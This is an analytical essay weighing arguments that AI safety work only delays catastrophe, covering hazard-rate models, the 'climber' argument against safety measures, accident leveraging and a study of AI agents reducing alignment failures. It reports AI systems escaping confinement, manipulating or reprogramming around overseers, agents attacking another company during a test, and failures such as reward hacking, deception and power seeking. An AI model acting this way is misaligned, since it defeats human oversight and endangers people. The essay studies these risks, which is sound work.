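In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that resembles the manifesto's account of dependence. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over those roles, that reason for serving people weakens. Companies and states that keep relying on human workers and judgement may lose to competitors that use AI instead. This could happen even if every AI system did just what its owner asked. They mainly fear permanent disempowerment rather than extinction, although people without influence might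 eventually be unable to get what they need to live.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual AI systems would be enough to prevent this. They want researchers to measure how much influence people still have and to study how to keep whole societies, as well as single machines, aligned with human interests. They also discuss rules to limit AI's influence, such as requirements for human oversight and taxes on AI-generated revenue, and ways to strengthen democratic institutions. David Krueger, a co-author, later proposed the compute rollback, so a person can believe that competition will push humanity aside, favour drastic measures, and still want to roll back only chips.

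Bostrom and Savulescu take a similar position. As Moen describes their proposals, they would fund research on threats to humanity's survival, strengthen institutions and extend international cooperation so that governments can regulate new technologies. Savulescu would add more surveillance and "moral enhancement", the use of social and perhaps biological methods to make people more cooperative and less aggressive. Moen finds these ideas far more promising than Kaczynski's, though he admits it is hard to judge whether they would work.

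All these writers disagree with Kaczynski about whether people can change the rules of the competition. If a law makes reckless companies unprofitable, selection will favour careful ones. Kaczynski considered a similar argument about the environment, that customers might refuse to buy from companies that pollute. He replied that companies shape public opinion with advertising and public relations, that people accept damage because they need jobs, and that the organisations best at weakening resistance gain the most power. AI companies could do all of this, and persuasive AI systems could help them.

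The selection argument is a good reason to expect regulation to be difficult and sometimes to fail. But Kaczynski's conclusion requires regulation always to fail in the end, and the agreement to protect the ozone layer did change what a worldwide industry made. The argument therefore supports a limited version of the first premise, that competition can push people to build and rely on dangerous machines that few of them want. That pressure comes from rivalry over AI under weak rules, though, and the rules of industrial societies are not fixed.

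### Advocates of a full rollback today

Few people now argue for ending industrial society by peaceful means. Moen names one academic philosopher who does, David Skrbina. Skrbina corresponded with Kaczynski for years and has called him "a revolutionary for our time", but doesn't endorse his calls for violence.

The most visible organisation is Anti-Tech Revolution, formerly Anti-Tech Resistance. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says it advocates dismantling the technological system by legal and non-violent means, and distinguishes it from violent extremists. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Tech Resistance*, activists founded the group in France in 2022, draw much of their ideology from Kaczynski's books and want a return to pre-industrial technology. Opponents also link the group to Kaczynski. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group itself critical of technology,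 quotes a warning from activist collectives in Lille that the newcomers were taking up his ideas.

Much of the group's activity is unremarkable. Its entry in a French directory, Low-tech Lab's *Anti-Tech Resistance*, lists courses in the critique of technology, talks, film evenings and outings where people learn farming and other low-tech skills. The group also disrupts events. Wikipedia describes its known activism as legal but lists several blockades, so "non-violent" is a safer description than "legal".

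One of those actions took place in Rennes in November 2024, at a conference on digital security and defence. In its press release about the action, *European Cyber Week* (2024), Anti-Tech Resistance boasts that it forced the cancellation of a talk. The group says eminent scientists consider AI the main existential threat to the human species and to life, and asks what will happen when terrorists get hold of extremely powerful systems. But it doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. Most of the text is about lost jobs, police surveillance, military uses of AI, American control of undersea cables, and the energy and water that data centres and chip factories consume.

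Governments could deal with nearly all of these complaints without ending industry, and the press release includes no demand that they end it. To justify ending industry, the group needs something like Kaczynski's claim that nobody can reform the system. According to Wikipedia, the group holds this view and hopes a revolution will set off a cascading failure of industrial technology. Even if the group brought this about peacefully, the result could be the sudden breakdown that Kaczynski himself expected to kill many people.

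## What it means to say that safety work only delays

Technical safety work could postpone a catastrophe that is certain to happen, lower the chance that one ever happens, or remove the danger. The second premise of the case for rollback is that safety work can only postpone the catastrophe.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for something close to this premise. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however capable the AI became and whoever tried to hack it. He thinks that confining an AI to an isolated computer "buys you time", but that the AI would eventually escape by exploiting a flaw in the equipment or manipulating people. Yampolskiy and the lawyer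 Tam Hunt argued in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that people must consider the risk in every future decade, not just the next one or two.

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, but he would keep AI systems built for narrow tasks and does not want to roll back industry. Advocates of rollback still need his reasoning, and whether it works depends on how the risk changes over time.

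### Constant and falling risks

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. Suppose it is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − h)^T. If h is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If safety work halves h to 0.5 per cent, the chance rises to about 61 per cent.

Both chances fall towards zero as the years go by. The average wait for the catastrophe is 1/h, so halving the hazard doubles the wait from 100 years to 200, but the catastrophe still comes. If AI is like this, safety work only delays the catastrophe.

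Now suppose that the hazard starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 5 per cent each year, to 0.95 per cent in the second year and about 0.9 per cent in the third. The yearly hazards never add up to more than 20 per cent, and the chance of survival levels off at about 82 per cent. The catastrophe will probably never happen, even though no year is perfectly safe and nobody has built a perpetual safety machine. If better research made the hazard shrink by 10 per cent a year instead, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 90 per cent.

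The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates of the risk from AI.

| Risk of extinction | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 1,000 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.5% every year | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 5% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 30%, once | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10%, once | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) plot the hazard rate, or the risk of catastrophe at each point in time. They show that long-run survival is possible only if this rate falls fast enough for the total area under the curve to be finite. If the rate merely halved each time the number of years doubled, the area would be infinite and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

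But a catastrophe that is "certain in the end" may be near or very distant. A constant hazard of 0.001 per cent a year also makes catastrophe certain, after an average of 100,000 years. According to the podcast's host, Yampolskiy has put the odds of AI eventually causing human extinction above 99 per cent. Without a date, that figure is consistent with a hazard of either 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent a year.

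### Risks that people run once

The last two rows of the table show a transition risk, which people face once, when they adopt a new technology. Suppose creating the first superintelligence carries a 30 per cent chance of extinction, and alignment research cuts this to 10 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 70 to 90 per cent and stays there, so the research has lowered the total probability of extinction rather than delayed it.

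McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a threat and would be powerful enough to eliminate the other threats, probably including any hostile superintelligence built later. Yampolskiy disagrees that the first system would stay aligned. He and Hunt say that it could reprogram itself or persuade people to reprogram it.

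There may also be more than one dangerous transition. The economist Chad Jones has modelled technological development as Russian roulette, in which each new technology carries its own chance of disaster. If each new generation of AI carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving ten generations would be about 35 per cent. The long-term chance of survival therefore depends heavily on whether the first safe superintelligence ends the danger or the next laboratory has to run the same risk again.

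The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that the danger will end. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad argues that little evidence supports this belief. One reason to hold it, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies can give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the hazard rises with new technology and then falls as people spend more on reducing it. But they assume that governments respond sensibly, and they admit that a bad enough policy could reverse the result. Growing richer also takes decades, so it would help little if superintelligence arrives soon.

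### What would show which pattern AI follows

Researchers have to estimate the hazard from lesser failures and from tests, because AI has never caused human extinction. If the hazard is constant, safety methods that work on one generation of models should keep failing on the next, and dangerous incidents should continue at about the same rate despite more research. If the hazard is falling fast, developers should get better at predicting failures before they release a model, and their fixes should work on more capable systems. Near-disasters should also become rarer, even as more people use AI.

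Evidence that the risk is faced only once is harder to find. It would depend partly on how many groups could build a superintelligence, since each might have to run the risk for itself. It would also depend on whether the first group could stop the others, which nobody can test until a superintelligence exists.

Yampolskiy thinks his view was confirmed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says he published a paper in 2012 predicting that AI would escape from any confinement. The incident is good evidence that confinement can fail, but a single failure can't show whether failures are becoming more or less likely. He also asks what else AI agents may have done unnoticed. This is a serious difficulty, because a fall in reported incidents could mean that systems are safer or that they are better at hiding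 what they do. Researchers can partly address this problem by planting faults and measuring how many their monitoring misses.

His main, more general argument is that developers can't verify that a superintelligence is safe because they can't predict everything it will do. If he is right, nobody can guarantee safety and the hazard will always be above zero. But the second premise requires the hazard to stay constant, which doesn't follow from his argument.

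### Applying the same test to rollback

Rollback can fail too. Suppose that governments dismantle the relevant industry and that it then has a 0.2 per cent chance of returning each year, a number that is again only an illustration. The chance of a return within a century would be 18 per cent, and on average the industry would come back after 500 years. The people living then would face the risk from AI again. If creating a superintelligence were as dangerous for them as it is now, the rollback would have postponed the risk without reducing it.

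Rolling back industry therefore also only delays extinction, unless the rollback is permanent or the chance of industry returning keeps shrinking fast enough. Yampolskiy's ban has the same weakness. Everyone capable of building a superintelligence would have to refrain forever, and governments would have to keep the ban working all that time without a failure, which is harder than his remark that "not doing things is very easy" suggests.

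Kaczynski thought that once people had gone without industrial technology for a generation or so, it would take centuries to rebuild. He wrote that "maybe" society would eventually industrialise again, but saw no use in worrying because "we can't predict or control events 500 or 1,000 years in the future". He left the problem to whoever would be alive by then. This attitude is reasonable, but it is also a defence of delay. Anyone who shares it can't dismiss safety work just because it only delays catastrophe, and has to argue that the delay is too short.

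A full rollback could do well by that measure, because little else would be likely to kill everyone while it lasted. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, since even at that level the chance would be only one in ten. The record of the genus *Homo*, which goes back about 2 million years, suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000.

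Only survivors can look back at their own history, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that it usually makes little difference. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly be those that became able to do so unusually quickly, so their records would be short. The result would not hold if intelligent observers always needed a fixed, very long time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

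These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be much lower. They suit a pre-industrial world fairly well, because they are based on people who had no modern technology to protect them. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction over 500 years would be about 0.6 per cent. But the figures leave out dangers that people create, so they can't be used to estimate the risk from the collapse that might accompany a full rollback, or the total risk under a compute rollback, which would leave nuclear weapons and biological laboratories in place.

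Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their model to show why stopping partway could be dangerous. If the hazard depends on the technology people already have, stagnation keeps it above zero for ever, which makes catastrophe inevitable. Returning the world to 1924 might lower the hazard at first, but people would relive the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that when some risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

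This result is a problem for anyone who would halt technology in general, but much less so for Krueger, because it concerns faster or slower progress overall. The 2024 version says that holding back particular dangerous technologies may work better. It also says that if the risk comes from developing new technology rather than from having it, complete stagnation is safest.

### When further delay stops paying

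Delay is most valuable if people use the time to make the eventual transition safer. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or other permanent ruin), and that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. He considers both numbers very uncertain, but thinks they need to be only roughly right because the risks he compares are so different in size.

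While people wait for superintelligence, other disasters might happen that an aligned one could have prevented. McAleese adds up the published estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, and climate and other environmental damage, and gets a total risk of about 0.003 per cent a year. That is roughly 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he says, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk.

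He thinks that future technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are a much greater danger. The estimates he uses put the combined risk from human-made dangers of this kind at about 8 per cent this century, or 0.08 per cent a year if spread evenly. At first, another year of alignment research would reduce AI risk by far more than that. But researchers will probably solve the easier problems first, so each further year should achieve less. Delay stops reducing total risk when the yearly fall in AI risk becomes smaller than the yearly risk from everything else.

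If, for example, the gain started at one percentage point and shrank by 5 per cent a year, it would take about 50 years to fall below 0.08 points. By then AI risk would have dropped from 50 to about 32 per cent, and waiting longer would do more harm than good. McAleese suggests slowing the other dangerous technologies as well, which would make a longer delay worthwhile.

Delay can lower the chance of survival if nobody uses the time to reduce the risk from AI. Suppose people could build a superintelligence now with a 30 per cent chance of extinction, or wait 20 years while facing other extinction risks of 0.5 per cent a year. If research cut the transition risk to 10 per cent in the meantime, their chance of survival would rise from 70 to 81 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, their chance would fall to 63 per cent.

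Delay has some value even if it doesn't change the eventual outcome. If the annual risk of catastrophe is constant, halving it from 1 to 0.5 per cent would cut the chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years from 39 to 22 per cent, which matters to people who expect to be alive then. But Thorstad calculates that if the risk is the same in every century, removing it entirely for one century adds only the value of one more century of human life, because the old risk returns afterwards.

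A full rollback might give humanity several more centuries, but people without computers could do little to make AI safer. They might also lose what researchers have already learned, in which case their descendants would face a greater risk than people do today. A compute rollback would at least let researchers continue with theory and small models, although McAleese notes that many alignment experiments require models like the ones developers will eventually use. It would also prevent a problem he expects from an ordinary delay, in which chips keep getting cheaper until small groups with no safety staff can afford to build a superintelligence.

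## Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that delaying a certain catastrophe could do harm, because AI would be more powerful by the time the catastrophe came. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her get higher first. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

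They think AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises, which they call "certain failure", "getting worse", "comparison" and "common decency".

1. Certain failure. AI will suffer a safety failure, for instance an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
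3. Comparison. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. For this argument to work, the failure has to be certain, but high falls only have to be worse than low ones on average. A particular high fall could turn out better than a low one, since there may be spikes under some parts of the cliff and pillows under others.

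Unlike the climber's chalk, most safety measures don't make later failures worse. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might be fatal. Once an AI system could kill everyone, better safety can hardly make its failure worse, unless one counts fates worse than death. The objection therefore applies to safety work on weaker systems that helps developers build one that could kill everyone.

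The paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, concludes against safety measures but doesn't call for a rollback. It mentions bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware only as possible consequences, and leaves open what governments should do. One reader on LessWrong objected that people worried about extinction mainly want a pause or a halt, which the climber story doesn't fit because a halt would stop the climb. So if the argument is sound, it supports a moratorium at least as much as a rollback.

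### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety work only makes disasters rarer, the next one will come later, when AI is more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. The first is "bottlenecking". Safety measures depend on regulators, programmers, off switches and other things of limited reliability. The second is the "perfection barrier". Safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas destruction requires no precision. The third is "equilibrium fluctuation". People might use AI to improve safety, but the balance between safety and danger would keep shifting. If Superman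 and Lex Luthor both keep growing stronger, Superman may usually be ahead, but falling behind even once would be disastrous, and the later it happened, the worse it would be.

These are good reasons to think the yearly risk will never be zero, but failure is certain only if that risk doesn't shrink fast enough. Fluctuation is the most serious of the three worries, since repeated lapses could stop the risk from shrinking, but the paper has no data on whether lapses become rarer.

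Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as giving antiviral drugs to someone an AI system is about to infect. But they doubt that these measures could cope with the worst failures, because the measures depend on the same fallible people and devices, and because harm is harder to undo than to prevent. Throwing a rock into a pond is easy, but smoothing out the ripples would take extraordinary control.

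Cappelen and colleagues also warn that mitigation could change when failures happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it occurs. A failure after 10 years does 100 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come after 5 years or 15, the average wait is still 10 years, but the average harm rises to 125 units. A measure that made the timing less predictable could therefore increase the average harm without delaying failure on average. They give no evidence that real measures have this effect, and they concede that the argument may not apply to some measures. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up but would also give her something to grab as she fell, so she might fall from higher and be hurt less.

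Holists say that people should look beyond the first failure. They argue that the climber might learn more from a broken ankle than from a harmless slip, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the argument about learning that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb too. They consider the argument about benefits too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

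A better example for the holist involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Doing so would make the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but you obviously should. If the later attacks will happen anyway, there is no point in keeping the first one small. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they might not happen anyway, since the village's destruction could lead the town to improve its security. They agree that this complicates the decision, which then depends on how likely an early disaster is to prevent a later, larger one.

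### Comparing an early disaster with a late one

A simple model compares the outcomes with and without safety work. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails early and causes harm L. With probability q, the shock leads to a permanent halt in AI development. Otherwise, development continues until it causes extinction, with harm E. With safety work, there is no early failure, and people avoid extinction with probability s.

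The expected loss is L + (1 − q)E without safety work and (1 − s)E with it. Safety work is therefore better when

s > q − L/E.

Let the early failure kill 10 million people and extinction kill 8 billion.

| Chance that an early failure leads to a permanent halt (q) | Chance that safety work prevents extinction (s) | Expected deaths without safety work | Expected deaths with safety work | Better choice |
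|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 7.21 billion | 5.6 billion | Safety work |
| 40% | 10% | 4.81 billion | 7.2 billion | No safety work |

With these numbers, L/E is about 0.1 per cent, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether s is larger than q. Counting the loss of future generations would make L/E even smaller. In the terrorist example, losing the village would not help save the town or the city, so q is zero and saving the village is right.

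The climber is the opposite case. She will fall whatever anyone does, so s is zero. If extinction were equally certain, safety work would be the worse choice whenever q was greater than about 1 in 800. Almost any hope of a ban would then be enough, which helps to explain why the argument seems so hard to reject. But if safety work has even a 5 per cent chance of preventing extinction, it is the worse choice only if q is also above 5 per cent.

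Cappelen and colleagues don't believe that extinction is certain. They say a superintelligence might ignore people, much as people ignore ants. They can consistently be sure that some AI failure will kill 10,000 people without being sure that any will kill everyone, but these beliefs make the case against safety work much less clear.

The model leaves out some important possibilities. Without safety work, the first serious failure might not come early, or might kill everyone, and either would lower q. Safety work could also lead to a halt without a disaster, if tests revealed dangerous behaviour and governments acted on the results, and the value of s should account for that.

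### Whether accidents lead to bans

The size of q depends largely on politics. Two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, took this up later with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), which describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If people did build it, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

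They think accidents could help bring about a ban. In their main example, someone develops an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI research. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents may therefore lower the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident into a ban when one happens. The argument could be a reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over licensing rules that prevent them. It doesn't mean that any particular accident is worth having, since one accident would do harm and may barely change the chance of a ban.

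According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, an accident is more likely to cause a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it and if developers couldn't easily fix the problem. But large accidents are less likely to happen than small ones. Their precedents include the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which injured nobody but badly damaged the American nuclear industry. They also give counterexamples. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments haven't banned the machines responsible.

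Even the successes fall well short of a permanent worldwide halt. Other countries went on building nuclear reactors after 1979, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne admit that no such ban has lasted close to a thousand years. Aeroplanes could replace airships, and coal and gas could replace nuclear power, but a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute for it. These precedents suggest that q is low for most accidents people would survive, and the incidents of 2026 have so far led to pauses rather than a permanent ban.

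Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, raise two further problems for accident leveraging. Companies could describe a minor accident as a glitch they can fix, while a near-extinction might come too late to help. A dangerous AI could also behave well until it was strong enough to win, in which case there would be no warning and giving up safety work would gain nothing.

They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. The model can't settle whether it is, because it treats 10 million early deaths as a small loss. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want to put more effort into making sure that an accident leads to an effective policy. That is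 much easier to defend than refusing to prevent accidents, but it is also compatible with doing safety work.

If a safety technology stopped an AI from destroying a city, the near miss would still be frightening, and *AI Survival Stories* allows that a near miss might be enough to produce a ban. Publicising near misses could therefore give some of the warning that a disaster would, without the deaths.

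Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to build support for a ban. They suggest that some people might even speed up automation to provoke a backlash. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that unrest over automation has usually led to delays instead of permanent bans. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England, although New Jersey still has a law, inspired by worries about automation, that forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A backlash in one country might also have little effect in another, since American workers, for example, have little influence on Chinese policy.

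*AI Survival Stories* includes sample probabilities that show how much more likely a ban would have to become to make up for lost safety work. Someone with most faith in bans might put the chance of a ban at 30 per cent, the chance of alignment without a ban at 20 per cent, and the chance of detection and shutdown if both failed at 10 per cent. If abandoning safety work reduced the last two chances to zero, the chance of a ban would have to rise to about 50 per cent to keep the overall chance of survival the same. Someone with more faith in alignment might put the three chances at 20, 50 and 40 per cent, and the chance of a ban would then have to rise to 76 per cent.

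These figures are only examples, and they cover near-extinction and loss of autonomy over several thousand years as well as extinction. The required increase in the chance of a ban would be smaller if AI might turn out harmless without safety work. But the calculation shows that, because safety work and bans can both contribute to survival, sacrificing safety work for a better chance of a ban makes sense only if that chance improves a great deal.

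Philosophers also disagree about s, the chance that alignment succeeds. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the claim that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. He compares AI with nations, which often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that nations deter each other because their powers are roughly comparable, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence. But they also say that their arguments don't prove alignment will fail, and that they never claimed its chance of success was extremely low. Even a small chance would be greater than the zero assumed in the climber story.

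### Safety work that speeds up development

Safety work might also do harm by bringing powerful AI forward. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers from a model and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. This can make a model less likely to give harmful replies, but it also makes the model more useful. Sterri and Skjelbred say that this and other alignment techniques were arguably crucial to AI's commercial success. That success attracts money, which pays for more powerful models.

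*AI Survival Stories* notes that human feedback may make models easier to use but doesn't seem to be a way to prevent humanity's destruction in the long run. If that is right, the technique may have sped up AI without doing much to prevent extinction. It is hard to tell how much it sped AI up, because companies had strong reasons to make their models useful and might soon have found another way to do it.

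A technique can be worth having even if it speeds up AI. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. On that estimate, a technique that brought superintelligence forward by two years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than two points.

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai gives a different reason to expect safety work to speed up the release of AI. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and assumes they are unlikely to release an AI while such a problem remains unsolved. Solving it lets them release the AI sooner, which leaves less time to solve problems they haven't noticed. Dai concludes that work on very legible problems does little to reduce the risk to humanity's survival and may even increase it. He would prefer researchers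 to make obscure problems more legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

Dai summarises a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano argues that researchers may have to solve legible problems in current models before they can solve obscure ones in future models. Dai accepts that this could sometimes be true but asks whether working on still less legible problems might be safer and more valuable.

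Several people who replied to Dai's post doubted that unsolved problems would keep leaders from releasing AI. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release AI anyway, solving the problems won't make them release it much sooner, and safety work may mainly make the release safer. Leaders who ignore unsolved problems would also be less likely to ban AI after an accident, which weakens the climber argument as well. Another reader complained that the fear of advancing AI had discouraged new ideas about alignment far more than it had slowed AI down.

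The worry about speed applies to some kinds of safety work much more than others. Training that makes a chatbot more obedient also makes it easier to sell, but a test that exposes a dangerous flaw usually makes it harder to sell. Monitoring may reveal problems that delay a product, or it may reassure customers enough to let AI do work they would otherwise have kept for people. Someone persuaded by this worry could therefore move from training AI's behaviour to testing it and still do safety work.

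### Safety work that makes AI acceptable

Some opponents of AI think safety work helps the industry even if it never speeds up research, because it makes AI seem acceptable. Jason Polak takes this view in *I do not support AI safety* (2025), on his personal website. He refuses to sign petitions for AI safety and objects to a statement by the Center for AI Safety that AI could bring profound benefits if people develop and use it safely. In his view, such statements treat AI's arrival as inevitable and merely try to make it less unpleasant. He objects even more strongly to laws and regulations, because they help AI become part of society. He would prefer AI to be "more unpleasant so that people outright reject it".

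Polak wants to destroy AI, by revolution if necessary, and calls advanced technological society the real enemy. He says AI is too dangerous for any law to make safe, but doesn't explain how it would cause extinction. He says it is better to fight for something unrealistic than to help the enemy, and he doesn't claim that refusing to support safety work will probably succeed. Comparing q and s wouldn't change his mind, but it should matter to anyone whose main aim is to prevent extinction.

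Sterri and Skjelbred point out that social movements have long faced the same choice. Some socialists feared that welfare reforms would make workers content with capitalism, and some opponents of animal farming fear that better treatment will make the practice seem acceptable. Polak could find support in *AI Survival Stories*, which warns that AI will become harder to resist as people build it into the economy, public culture and their own lives. If safety rules persuade hospitals and banks to rely on AI, a later ban will cost them more.

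But people put up with very unpleasant technologies if they find them useful enough, as they do with cars despite the air pollution. AI could therefore become more harmful without becoming unpopular enough for governments to ban it. Companies can also win acceptance with low prices and useful products, so if a few campaigners refused to support safety, it might make little difference to how quickly AI spreads.

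Refusing to support safety work could also weaken a campaign against AI. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that it is hard to use an accident to argue convincingly for safety if you did nothing to prevent it. Campaigners who had hoped for a worse product would struggle to persuade the public that they were trying to protect people. Those who had warned of a particular danger and proposed a remedy could argue more convincingly after an accident that the remedy hadn't been enough.

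## What the evidence shows about technical safety work

Researchers can measure how often existing models misbehave, whether training makes them misbehave less, and whether the same training works on more capable models, but no experiment can measure the chance that safety work prevents extinction. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported progress on all ten kinds of misbehaviour they had tried to reduce. A month earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company during a test.

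### Reducing known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten alignment failures in small, openly available models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, devised training methods and used each method to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results so they could build on one another's work.

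The researchers tried to make the scores hard to inflate. The agents never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to train the small models on answers from a stronger one. The researchers also rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

Each score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result was closed by training. If a model answered honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the score is 50 per cent, because training closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 81 per cent of the gap on each of two tests and 1 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 54 per cent but a geometric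 mean of 19 per cent.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it has the information to know is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
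| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its answers | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

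The improvements carried over to another test that the agents had no information about, and to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in almost all of the simulated conversations that the auditing tool Petri used to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that training can do more than teach a model to pass one test. But the best method for sycophancy left about three quarters of the gap open, and the best method for deception left nearly a fifth.

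For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for correcting seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Anthropic makes the difference look larger in its summary, where it reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent. The paper's figures show that the best human idea closed 51 per cent.

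The agents may be useful even if they are no better than people, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no clear difference to its results. If these findings hold for harder problems, developers could do much more safety research as AI improves, which might help safety keep up with capability. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier project, also used an AI agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

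Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to what AI companies might do in future. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training.

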